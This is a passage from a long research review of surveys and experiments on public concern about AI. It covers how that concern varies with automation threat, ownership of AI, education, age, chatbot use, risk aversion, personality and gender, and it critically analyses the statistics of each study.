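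| 4 | 729 | Robots among the workers in an imaginary community | Black workers' average bonus was $1.29 below white workers', compared with $4.67 without robots |
| 5 | 583 | Writing a short essay about the growing robot workforce | No overall change |
| 6 | 607 | Text about robots marrying people, taking jobs and running for office | Human outgroups rated 5.2 points higher out of 100 |

Combining their studies, they estimated that robots reduced prejudice by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

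A simple alternative explanation for the result of Study 3 is that someone who has just considered a robot as a son-in-law may rate any human more highly by comparison, without feeling closer to humanity. Studies 5 and 6 did measure panhumanism, and it rose in both. In Study 5, though, people who had written about robots identified with only about one more human group out of 12 and were no less prejudiced. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar task of sorting groups into boxes distracted participants, or that the result was due to chance.

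They also report evidence against their optimism. Across 37 countries over 42 years, open prejudice increased more in the countries that automated fastest, and rising unemployment partly explained the link.

#### Can both be right?

Jackson and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how people think of automation. People draw together when they see it as another group, as with a humanoid robot that has a place in the community, and compete when they see it as an economic change, as with a self-checkout machine. Most of the experiments fit this explanation. The robots in Studies 3 and 4 were possible in-laws and colleagues, while Gamez-Djokic and Waytz described a company automating tasks to save money.

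They also suggest that people who don't know that machines took their jobs may blame immigrants instead. This could explain the findings on workers at risk of automation, but it can't explain why people in the surveys who openly worried about automation were more hostile to immigrants.

Newer experiments by Xu and colleagues, with participants in China, make the disagreement harder to resolve. The researchers distinguish between making people aware of robots and making them feel threatened by robots, and argue that only awareness brings humans together. In one experiment, 270 people wrote about either the threats robots pose or the help they could give. Those who wrote about threats were more worried about the future of humanity and less willing to help others (4.86 compared with 5.11 on a seven-point scale). Panhumanism did not account for the difference.

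In one experiment, 400 people read a news article that described robots either as a real threat to human jobs or as a passing fad. They then rated how willing they were to help a person they had named from either their own group or an outgroup. The threatening article reduced willingness to help the outgroup member from 4.26 to 3.76 but made no difference for the ingroup member. Xu and colleagues suggest that people don't credit robots with full minds, so they can't treat robots as a proper outgroup and look for one among humans instead.

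The distinction between awareness and threat doesn't fully explain the different results, because Xu and colleagues modelled their articles partly on the ones from Jackson's Study 2. Both studies compared articles about robots taking jobs with articles describing robots as a fad, yet the American participants became slightly less prejudiced and the Chinese participants less helpful to outsiders. The studies differed in country and in what they measured, and a person can feel less prejudiced against immigrants as a group but still be less willing to help a particular stranger.

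Some of these effects may not be real. The significant results in Jackson's Study 2 had p-values of 0.044 and 0.048, and several of Xu's main results fell between 0.02 and 0.05. Studies with a good chance of detecting a real effect should usually produce much smaller p-values. Hostility to immigrants and fear of automation probably were correlated in American and European surveys up to 2017, but it is still unclear whether one causes the other.

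### Fear of the companies that own AI

A translator might think of translation software as a tool, no more alien than a dictionary, and happily use it if she owned it. She might still worry that the company that owns it will undercut her rates and keep copies of her clients' documents. She would agree with the statement in Gabbiadini and colleagues' questionnaire that the spread of AI is costing people jobs. Her answer would count as feeling threatened by AI, although the outgroup she fears is made up of people.

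She may be more typical than someone who fears AI itself. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, more Americans were concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI systems doing so, though some of those concerned about people will have been thinking of criminals or governments rather than companies.

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) deals with part of this problem by measuring the threats AI poses rather than fear of AI itself. In its example, an AI system decides whether someone gets a loan, and the person fears the threat the system poses, not the system itself. This still leaves out the bank, which chose to use the system and set the terms of the loan.

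Intergroup threat theory can describe the translator's fear if the company is the outgroup, but its predictions then change. If AI itself is the outgroup, concern should rise as AI becomes more autonomous, whoever owns it. If the company is the outgroup, concern should depend on who the owners are and whose side they seem to be on. Between 2023 and 2026, Republicans and Democrats lived with the same AI systems, yet their concern moved in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if both were reacting only to the systems themselves.

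An experiment could separate the two fears by describing the same AI system to everyone while varying both its autonomy and its owner, for example a large technology company or a public library. The translator should respond mainly to the owner, and someone who sees AI as an outgroup mainly to the autonomy. The experiment would also need separate questions about what the owner might do and what the AI might do. *Suspicious of AI?* counts both the fear that authorities will use AI to oppress people and the fear that AI itself will oppress them as AI-related conspiracy beliefs, but greater autonomy could affect the two fears differently, because a government that wants to control its citizens has little use for an AI system it can't control.

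## Education, age and experience of using AI

People who fear AI, or the companies that own it, vary widely in how much they know about either. A solicitor with two degrees may never have used a chatbot, and a teenager who uses one every day may not know how it works. To test whether familiarity with AI reassures people, researchers have to separate formal education, knowledge of AI, and exposure, meaning how much a person has used or encountered AI systems.

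Education, age and experience of using AI could each plausibly raise or lower worry about it. Graduates may find it easier to retrain if AI takes over part of their work, but many do office work that chatbots can help with. Someone who learns how AI works may stop fearing robots from films but begin to worry that engineers can't fully explain their own systems. A chatbot can reassure people by being useful or by making silly mistakes, but it can also alarm them by finishing in ten seconds a job for which they charge an hour's pay.

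### Education and knowledge

*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew survey results from 25 countries. In about half of them, people with less education were more likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Older people and those who spent less time online were also more concerned in many countries. These groups overlap. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of those under 35, and older Greeks probably also have less schooling and spend less time online. The paper reports each difference separately, so it is unclear how much education matters among people of the same age. Travis M.'s October 2025 regression included both age and education, and education didn't predict overall concern.

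Comparing countries suggests the opposite. Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, where people tend to have more schooling. As with democracy, the pattern among countries may not hold among individuals.

Education is also associated with more support for regulating AI, even though more educated people are often less uneasy about it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* is based on a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Agreement that AI requires regulation rose with education, age, income and knowledge of AI. The regression held perceived risk constant, so the link with education can't simply be due to educated people seeing more danger in AI.

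People who want AI regulated may not want strict rules. When the same respondents chose between packages of rules, elite respondents favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. The study defined the elite as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, so the difference may have more to do with money or work than with schooling. Still, if researchers ask only whether AI needs rules, educated people could look more cautious than they are.

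Less advantaged people seem more worried about their own jobs. For a study led by Florian Stoeckel, YouGov surveyed more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries in spring 2025 (University of Exeter, *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*). On average, a third saw generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) as an opportunity for their job security, a third as a threat, and a third as both. In the UK, 58% of people who considered themselves working class saw a threat, compared with 32% of those who considered themselves middle or upper class. A year later, a European Commission survey of 18 member states found that fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less-educated people, according to Stan (2026) in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*.

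These results are about class rather than education, but they suggest one reason why people with less schooling are often more uneasy about AI. People who would struggle to find another job have more to lose from automation, however well they understand the technology.

There is less evidence on knowledge of AI, partly because pollsters often ask only how much people have heard about it, and a person can hear a lot about AI without understanding it. In South Korea, Poushter and colleagues found that 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Enthusiasts probably seek out news about AI, so the difference doesn't show that news makes people enthusiastic. The Serbian study of ChatGPT did test people's knowledge, and its results suggest that knowledge may affect different people differently.

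### Age

Younger Americans are more familiar with AI than older Americans but more pessimistic about its effect on society. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) breaks down Pew's February 2026 survey by age. Two-thirds of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, and the same share used them. Among people aged 65 and over, 20% had heard a lot and 23% used them. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those 65 and over.

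Part of this gap exists because older people are less sure what to think. In the oldest group, 21% said they were not sure about AI's impact, compared with 8% of the youngest. If we leave out the people who were not sure, the negative shares are about 52% and 44%, and the gap falls from 13 points to 8.

In 2023, 42% of Americans under 30 told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 61% of those aged 65 and over. By June 2026, the figure for under-30s had risen to 55%, and the gap between the two groups had shrunk from 19 points to 4. The table combines McClain and Park's figures on concern with Gottfried and colleagues' figures on chatbot use.

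| Age | More concerned, 2023 | More concerned, 2024 | More concerned, 2026 | Use chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 55% | 55% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 51% | 41% | 61% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 47% | 25% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 59% | 12% | 23% |

Chatbot use grew in every age group, but concern did not change consistently with it. Between 2024 and 2026, use rose by 11 points among both the youngest and the oldest adults. Concern rose by 16 points among the youngest and not at all among the oldest. Pew changed its question about chatbots between the two surveys, so the increases in use are approximate.

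People aged 50 to 64 fit the idea that familiarity with AI reduces concern about it. Their use of chatbots rose by 17 points and their concern fell by 9. The clearest evidence against the idea comes from people under 30. Gottfried and colleagues found that 33% of them had used ChatGPT in 2023. By 2026 the share was 61%, but their concern had not fallen.

New people entering the age group can't explain the rise in concern among young adults. About a quarter of the people who were 18 to 29 in 2023 had turned 30 by 2026 and been replaced by younger people. For this turnover alone to produce a 13-point rise, the newcomers would have to be 52 points more likely to be concerned than the people they replaced. Party doesn't explain much of the rise either. If 60% of young adults were Democrats whose concern rose by 10 points, and 40% were Republicans whose concern fell by 10, the net rise would be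 only 2 points.

The share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the largest increase of any age group. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. But people aged 50 to 64 were just as likely as the under-30s to expect fewer jobs, and only 47% of them were more concerned than excited about AI. Perhaps the prospect of fewer jobs matters more to someone looking for a first job than to someone near retirement.

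Some young people may also worry about AI because of what they have noticed while using it. A fifth of adults under 30, or about 30% of chatbot users in that age group, said that chatbots hurt their own creativity. About 9% of chatbot users aged 65 and over said the same.

Using AI could still have a reassuring effect. If starting to use ChatGPT made a person 10 points less likely to be concerned, the 28-point increase in use among young adults would have lowered their concern by about 3 points. Other influences, such as bad news about jobs, would then have had to raise it by about 16 points to produce the 13-point rise. The Pew figures rule out only the stronger claim that people will stop worrying about AI as they get used to it.

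The age pattern also depends on which worry a survey measures. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. But Pew's surveys that summer found that younger adults were less concerned about AI in general. The age gap in the YouGov poll probably has little to do with AI, because young people were also more concerned about human extinction from any cause (62% compared with 29%), and more of them thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade.

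Age patterns outside the United States look more like the American pattern of 2023. In most of the 25 countries that Poushter and colleagues compared in 2025, people aged 50 and over were more concerned than those under 35. In all eight countries in the University of Exeter study, people over 30 were more likely than younger people to see generative AI as a threat to their job security. The European Commission found that younger people were among the most afraid of losing work. This may mean that Europe is now following the United States, but the finding came from a survey that asked different questions.

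### Users and non-users

Comparisons of AI users with non-users have produced opposite results. In the April 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 American citizens, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

Frequent users of AI were about as concerned as never-users about nuclear weapons ending humanity (70% and 69%), so their greater concern about AI doesn't simply reflect more anxiety about everything. The gap isn't entirely specific to AI, though, because never-users were also less concerned about some of the other possible causes of extinction.

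Age probably accounts for part of the gap. Suppose that concern depended only on age, at 60% for people under 30, 45% for the middle-aged and 30% for people 65 and over. Suppose also that half of frequent users were under 30 and 5% were 65 or over, compared with 10% and 35% of never-users. Then 52% of frequent users and 41% of never-users would be concerned. Even with such a large age difference between the groups, age would explain only about 11 of the 26 points.

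Another part may come from people who had no opinion. Frequent users were at least as likely as Americans in general to support a pause in AI development, but they were also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure. In early 2023, many people who had never tried AI had probably not thought about whether it could end humanity.

Two years later, European data showed the opposite. The University of Exeter reports that in the UK, 48% of people who didn't use generative AI saw it as a threat to their job security, compared with 21% of those who did. In Hungary the figures were 29% and 16%. Views differed more by whether people used AI than by age, gender or class, and even occasional users were more likely than non-users to see it as an opportunity.

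Class can explain only a little of the British gap between users and non-users. If 30% of non-users and 10% of users considered themselves working class, the 26-point difference between classes would account for about 5 of the gap's 27 points. The kind of work people do may also matter. An accountant whose firm has bought an AI system may use it daily and expect to keep her job, while a call-centre worker may have no reason to use one but good reason to fear it. Some people may also refuse to try AI because they already dislike or worry about it.

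The two studies don't contradict each other, because a person can think AI will help her career and also fear that it could end humanity. They also come from different countries and years. Neither can show what using AI does to people's views, since the respondents decided for themselves whether to use it.

### An experiment with ChatGPT

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested the effects of using AI in an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK in July 2023. They encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to use it. Everyone then improved a badly written email, judged two opposing texts about a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage. Afterwards, the participants gave their views on AI, their jobs and social policy.

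| Share who agreed, or thought it likely | Told not to use ChatGPT | Encouraged to use ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | 39% | −10 points |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | 58% | −8 points |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | 71% | +9 points |
| AI or other technology will replace my job | 19% | 16% | −3 points (not significant) |

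The effects on general views of AI are probably real. Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more negative, so they weren't looking for this result. If ChatGPT use had no effect, a difference as large as the one in seeing AI as a threat to humanity would appear in only about one in a thousand experiments. But the size of that difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. The two groups also overlapped heavily, and ChatGPT use accounted for about 1% of the variance in this view.

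The experiment measured views immediately after the tasks, and the survey took most people about half an hour. The effect may fade within days or grow with months of use. The statement about humanity also measures a belief rather than worry.

A second problem with the comparison is that the control group did the tasks knowing that a tool which could help them was off limits. This may have made some of them more wary of AI, which would make ChatGPT look more reassuring than it was. In an earlier test, Haslberger and colleagues tried a control group that heard nothing about AI, but they dropped it because its members gave worse answers and many of them used ChatGPT anyway.

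It is also unclear what reassured people. Most of those who used ChatGPT found it useful, which may have made AI seem less sinister. But when participants described their views on AI and jobs in their own words, those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly more about the technology's limitations and slightly less about job losses. If seeing what ChatGPT couldn't do in 2023 reassured them, a more capable system might reassure people less.

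People who had used ChatGPT wanted fewer limits on AI but more help from the government. Their support for publicly provided training was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale, and they placed themselves slightly further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected to benefit from AI but thought that other people might not.

Education made little difference to most of these results. In the group that didn't use ChatGPT, 51% of people without a degree and 48% of graduates saw AI as a threat to humanity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The exception was fear of losing a job to someone with better technological skills. Among people without a degree, 6% of those who hadn't used ChatGPT thought this likely, compared with 14% of those who had. Among graduates, the share was 11% without ChatGPT and 8% with it. Only about 210 participants had no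 degree, and this was one of many comparisons, so the result needs replicating. If it holds up, half an hour with a chatbot can make people less worried about AI's threat to humanity but more worried about competing with their colleagues.

### How selection could produce both results

Using ChatGPT made British participants less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, but frequent AI users in the American poll were more concerned about AI ending humanity than people who never used it. Both can be true if people who choose to use AI were already more worried.

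Suppose a quarter of the population follows news about AI closely. If nobody used AI, 80% of these people would worry about it, compared with 35% of everyone else. Using AI makes everyone 10 percentage points less likely to worry. In early 2023, 80% of those who follow the news closely use AI, but only 5% of everyone else does.

| Group | Share of population | Share worried |
|---|---|---|
| Followers who use AI | 20% | 70% |
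| Followers who don't | 5% | 80% |
| Others who use AI | 4% | 25% |
| Others who don't | 71% | 35% |

In this example, 63% of users and 38% of non-users are worried, almost exactly as in the YouGov poll, even though using AI reassures everyone who tries it. The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. Few people used AI in early 2023, and those who did were probably unusually interested in it. Many of them would have read the warnings about extinction in the news that spring.

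Selection could also work in the opposite direction. By 2025, many more people had tried chatbots, and many of those who still hadn't may have distrusted them. This would make users look less worried than non-users, as in the University of Exeter study, even if using AI had no effect on worry. In the experiment, using ChatGPT reduced the share who expected technology to replace them by 3 points, and the confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than about 7. The British gap between users and non-users was 27 points. Selection probably accounts for much of that gap, although long-term use may have a larger effect than one session, and the questions differed.

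Assigning ChatGPT use at random removed this problem within the experiment, but it couldn't make the participants typical of the population. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, although 23% said they never used it. About two-thirds were men and 79% had a degree. Haslberger and colleagues call the sample near-representative and weighted it to correct for such imbalances, but weighting can't show how people without an account would have reacted.

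The experiment left out people without an account, but only 16% of the 34,211 people YouGov asked in April and May 2023 had one. If using ChatGPT made account holders 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity but everyone else 2 points more likely, the average effect on the population would be about zero. Most of the people who have taken up chatbots since then come from the group without accounts.

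## General risk aversion, personality and gender

People who opened ChatGPT accounts in its first months probably differed from everyone else in temperament as well as in knowledge of AI. Some people avoid anything uncertain, and some worry about most things. If these tendencies carry over to AI, people's answers to poll questions about AI risk may reflect their temperament more than their view of AI.

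### Risk aversion, anxiety and neuroticism

General risk aversion is a dislike of uncertain or dangerous choices across many areas of life. It differs from anxiety, which is a feeling of unease, and from neuroticism, the personality trait of feeling anxious, tense or sad often and easily. A cautious woman who insures everything she owns may rarely feel anxious, while an anxious man may gamble every weekend. Either may have no opinion about AI, and a calm gambler may conclude from the research that AI is dangerous.

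In a survey that Northeastern University (2026) describes, researchers measured risk aversion by asking people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so the researchers classified anyone who took the guaranteed sum as risk-averse. The measure is coarse because it doesn't distinguish degrees of risk aversion. Someone who would swap the gamble for $600 and someone who would want at least $990 both take the guaranteed $1,000, although the first is far more risk-averse.

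In other surveys, people rate their own willingness to take risks. *Sources of Inequality at Birth* uses a question about whether people are prepared to take risks, answered on a scale of 0 to 10. A self-rating covers more situations than a single gamble, but people tend to compare themselves with those they know, so a mountaineer who knows other mountaineers may think of herself as careful. Neuroticism questionnaires have items about moods instead, such as whether a person "can be tense".

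Most researchers would expect risk-averse people to be warier of AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that people who tolerate risk may see AI as an opportunity, while people who don't may focus on the loss of jobs, privacy or control.

### Risk aversion and six uses of AI

The main test of this idea, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite. It surveyed an opt-in sample of 3,524 American adults in May 2021, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and region. It also surveyed 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI, nearly all of whom had worked in technical fields.

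Participants rated four statements for each of four values:

- individualism, or wanting people to look after themselves without interference from society
- egalitarianism, or wanting more equality between groups
- general risk aversion, measured with statements about everyday lifestyle risks
- techno-scepticism, or discomfort with new technology and distrust of the people who develop it.

Participants then said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, carefully managed, and regulated by the government. They answered first about AI in general and then about particular uses: predictive policing, automating work, medical diagnosis, driverless cars, personalised recommendations and autonomous weapons. Members of the public saw three of the six uses, each with a short description of a benefit and a danger. None of the questions measured worry, so the results are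 about support for AI rather than concern about it.

Risk-averse people supported the use of AI more than other people did across the six uses. Techno-sceptics supported it less. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that risk aversion usually goes with scepticism about new technologies, so AI looks like an exception.

Cautious people may see AI as protection, since the descriptions mentioned earlier detection of disease, fewer road accidents and fewer soldiers in danger. But risk-averse members of the public were also more supportive of personalised recommendations, which were described without any safety benefit.

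The result may also depend on which other traits are in the model. The coefficient for risk aversion describes differences among people who are equally techno-sceptical. If the two traits correlated at 0.4, and their coefficients for support were 0.16 for risk aversion and −0.4 for techno-scepticism, the simple correlation between risk aversion and support would be 0.16 + 0.4 × (−0.4) = 0. Risk-averse people would then be no more supportive of AI than anyone else, despite the positive coefficient.

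Some participants may have agreed with whatever they read. Individualism and egalitarianism are usually opposed, yet both were associated with seeing more personal benefit in AI. The two values were also much less opposed in the full public sample than among the students, and they became more opposed when O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed inattentive participants, as one would expect if some people agreed with everything. The researchers report that removing these participants made little difference to most of their other results, so indiscriminate agreement is probably not the whole explanation.

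#### What the model can show

A structural equation model treats each value as a hidden variable, inferred from people's answers to four statements about it. A computer looks for the coefficients that best reproduce the correlations in the data. A good fit means that the assumed relationships could have produced the data, but other models can fit equally well, including ones that reverse the direction of some of the assumed effects.

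O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values shape views of AI and not the other way round. They argued that AI was too small a part of public debate to change people's basic values, and they asked about values before they mentioned AI. This is convincing for risk aversion, since few people in 2021 would have changed how they felt about lifestyle risks because of AI. It is less convincing for techno-scepticism, because one of the statements used to measure it was "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", and someone might agree with that because they were alarmed by AI.

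The researchers also compared their model with one that removed the links from the four values to views of AI.

| View of AI | Variance explained by the full model | Without links from the four values |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 27% | 13% |
| It will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| It should be used | 47% | 46% |
| It should be carefully managed | 24% | 9% |
| Government should regulate it | 20% | 8% |

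The four values clearly help to predict most of these views. They add almost nothing to the prediction of support for using AI, because the model already includes expected benefit, and people who expect a benefit want AI used. The table reports only the combined contribution of the four values, so it doesn't show how much risk aversion contributes.

Other studies also suggest that attitudes to technology matter more than attitudes to risk. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* lists support for the precautionary principle among the main variables associated with concern about AI. The principle is that society should hold back an innovation until there is good evidence that it is safe, so a person can support it and still take risks in their own life. Belief in the benefits of science and technology was the strongest predictor in Flanders and Nungsari's international data, though removing it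 made their model only about two percentage points less likely to rank a person with a favourable view of AI above one with an unfavourable view.

### Personality

Most studies of personality and AI measure the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, measured all five in 298 Americans from MTurk. They added conspiracy mentality (a general readiness to believe that powerful people act in secret) and three "dark" traits, including narcissism. The outcome was a 12-item scale on which a high score meant a favourable attitude to AI.

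| Trait | Correlation with a favourable attitude | β with all traits in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Age | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Neuroticism | −0.07 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |

Stein and colleagues predicted that neurotic people would be more negative about AI, but found no good evidence of this. In their sample of 298 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was about −0.18 to 0.04, so any link is small at most. All 11 predictors together explained 14% of the variance in attitudes toward AI, and the dark traits added less than 1%.

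In a study from June 2023, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano report that people who were more neurotic or lonelier had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Views were more favourable among agreeable people, people who were comfortable with technology, and people with better social lives and self-esteem. The participants were 402 Americans from Prolific, and most of them disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*).

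Wording may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Someone who worries about many things can easily agree with a sentence that begins "I worry that". Stein and colleagues' scale mixed positive and negative statements and covered beliefs and intentions as well as feelings. The personality questionnaire in the 2023 study had only ten items, two per trait. Such short measures are noisy and usually make links look weaker than they are, so the true link with neuroticism in that sample may have been stronger than observed.

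*Affective neuroscience theory and attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that people who were more prone to sadness were more afraid of AI. None of these studies shows whether the personality trait or the attitude to AI came first. Gloomy people may expect the worst from AI. Expecting the worst could also make people gloomy, though AI would have to be very important in someone's life to change their personality.

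Trust is linked to views of AI more consistently than anxiety is. Agreeable people tend to trust others, and people with a conspiracy mentality distrust governments and other powerful institutions. Schepman and Rodway tested trust directly in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*. According to the summary in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), people who trusted others were more positive about AI, and people who distrusted corporations were more negative. This fits the evidence that many people who fear AI are thinking of the companies and governments that control it.

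#### Two studies of fear that do not measure temperament

Coelho and colleagues asked 159 Americans on Prolific about the technological singularity, the point at which AI would surpass human intelligence and begin to improve itself. People who feared it more had less favourable attitudes to AI, but the correlation was only −0.30. On average, participants leaned towards both a favourable attitude to AI and fear of the singularity, so many people evidently like current AI but fear what it may become.

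In Coelho and colleagues' full model, however, fear had a positive total effect on attitudes to AI (0.32). The model also included general feelings about the singularity, such as optimism, which overlapped heavily with fear, so we can't conclude that frightening people makes them like AI. Holding those feelings constant using only the simple correlations gives a coefficient for fear of about 0.05, which is practically zero. Overlapping predictors reversed the sign of the link between fear and attitudes to AI, as they may have done for risk aversion in the 2021 survey.

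Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults in 2024, recruited through mailing lists, social media and public institutions. Age, gender, marital status, employment and AI use explained 8% of the variance in general anxiety about AI. Adding five psychological measures raised this to 51%, and the researchers concluded that psychological dispositions matter more than demographics.

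That conclusion goes too far, because the five measures were mostly about AI or technology too. One was anxiety about AI replacing jobs, and another was the feeling that people overlook AI's effects on society. Both came from the same source as the scale of general AI anxiety that they predicted. People who are anxious about AI in one way are, unsurprisingly, anxious about it in another. Uğur and Dursun did not measure how anxious people were about anything else. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. With 1,151 people and ten predictors, a regression that explains 51% of the variance should have an F statistic (the standard test of a whole regression) of about 120, but they report 46.

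### The gender gap

Women are more worried about AI than men in most studies, including Travis M.'s. In Castelo and Ward's data, women saw more risk in driverless cars, medical AI and AI in general. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* found that women were more anxious about AI, used it less and were less confident in their knowledge of it. An analysis of ten advanced economies, described by the University of Oxford, found a gender gap in attitudes to automation and AI at work. The gap may be larger for more extreme scenarios. In Coelho and colleagues' small sample, a randomly chosen woman fears the singularity more than a randomly chosen man about 63% of the time.

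There are exceptions. Stein and colleagues found no gender difference in attitudes to AI. In Uğur and Dursun's survey, women were more likely to suspect that people misuse AI for surveillance and control, but men felt more uncomfortable interacting with it. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) asked engineering students to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and found no significant link with gender in the 664 answers. This could be because women who choose engineering are unusually comfortable with technology. The question also asked about probability rather than worry, and women may worry more than men about a danger that both think equally likely.

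#### Risk orientation and jobs

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, in *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether attitudes to risk explain the gender gap in views of AI. In late 2023, they surveyed about 3,000 people in Canada and the United States. They measured attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between $1,000 and a gamble, and also asked whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38 on a ten-point scale, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*.

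Women's average rating of AI's risks relative to its benefits was 11% higher than men's (4.87 versus 4.38). Several reports misdescribe this as women being "11% more likely" to think the risks outweigh the benefits. Both averages fall below the middle of the scale, so the typical woman in the survey leaned slightly towards thinking the benefits were greater. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a randomly chosen woman would see more risk than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time.

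Borwein and colleagues identify two reasons why women see more risk in AI than men do: women are more risk-averse in general, and their jobs are more exposed to AI. Neither seems to be enough to explain the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that women saw more risk than men both when AI was likely to complement their jobs and when their jobs were at risk of automation. ScienceBlog reports that the gap also persisted among people with the same level of education.

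The Brighter Side of News reports in *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* that men and women who chose a gamble over a guaranteed sum saw similar risk in AI. Women saw clearly more risk than men only among those who took the guaranteed sum. If women saw more risk in AI only because more of them are risk-averse, the gap should have disappeared in both groups.

Suppose 75% of women and 60% of men took the guaranteed sum, and people who took it rated AI a full point riskier than people who gambled. The difference in risk aversion would then account for 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 points of the 0.49-point gap between women and men. The measure is coarse, though, and may understate the importance of risk aversion, since the women who took the guaranteed sum may have been more cautious than the men who did.

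An experiment in the same survey gives better evidence that uncertainty matters. The researchers varied the probability that a company's adoption of AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. As that probability fell, women's support for adopting AI fell faster than men's. Euronews (2026) reports that the gender gap in support disappeared when the job gains were certain. ScienceBlog adds that women's support for regulation depended on the expected job losses, while men's hardly changed.

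Because the researchers assigned the probabilities at random, the experiment shows that uncertainty about jobs affects women's support more than men's, but it can't show that risk aversion is the reason. A woman who expects to be among those laid off would also respond strongly to the chance of layoffs, even if she is willing to take financial risks. The experiment dealt only with jobs, so it may not explain why women are also more afraid of an AI system that surpasses human intelligence.

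The gender gap may have little to do with AI in particular. Northeastern University reports that it was about as large as the well-known gender gap in attitudes to international trade, which also benefits some workers and puts others out of work.

#### The white male effect

Risk researchers found similar gaps long before they studied AI. Since the 1990s they have reported that white men tend to see less danger in hazards such as nuclear power and pollution than women and non-white men do, a pattern they call the white male effect. In 2007 Dan Kahan and his colleagues attributed it to cultural values, arguing that men who favour hierarchy and individual freedom play down a risk when taking it seriously would threaten activities or institutions that matter to their identity.

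If the gender gap over AI had the same cause, it should shrink when researchers compare men and women with the same values. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues controlled for individualism and egalitarianism, but men still expected more benefit from AI and supported its use more. Individualists were more favourable to AI, as Kahan's explanation predicts, but so were egalitarians, who are usually warier of technological risks.

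The study did not test whether the gender gap differs by race, which is the distinctive feature of the white male effect. Stein and colleagues note that earlier research found more concern about AI among women and among ethnic minorities. That finding is compatible with white men being unusually unconcerned, but it doesn't show whether Black men, for example, are as concerned as women.

The partisan gap over AI has also reversed since O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran their survey. In the older research, the white men who saw the least danger tended to be conservative, so concern about AI now looks more like concern about nuclear power or pollution.

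### Are people who worry about AI simply worriers?

If people were concerned about AI only because they worry about everything, their worry about AI should correlate with their worry about something unrelated, such as earthquakes, almost as strongly as with their own worry about AI a few months later. The correlation between worry about AI and worry about earthquakes should be around 0.6 if answers about worry are as stable as answers to Annenberg's question about AI's impact. Neuroticism should also strongly predict concern about AI, and that concern should rise and fall with concern about other things.

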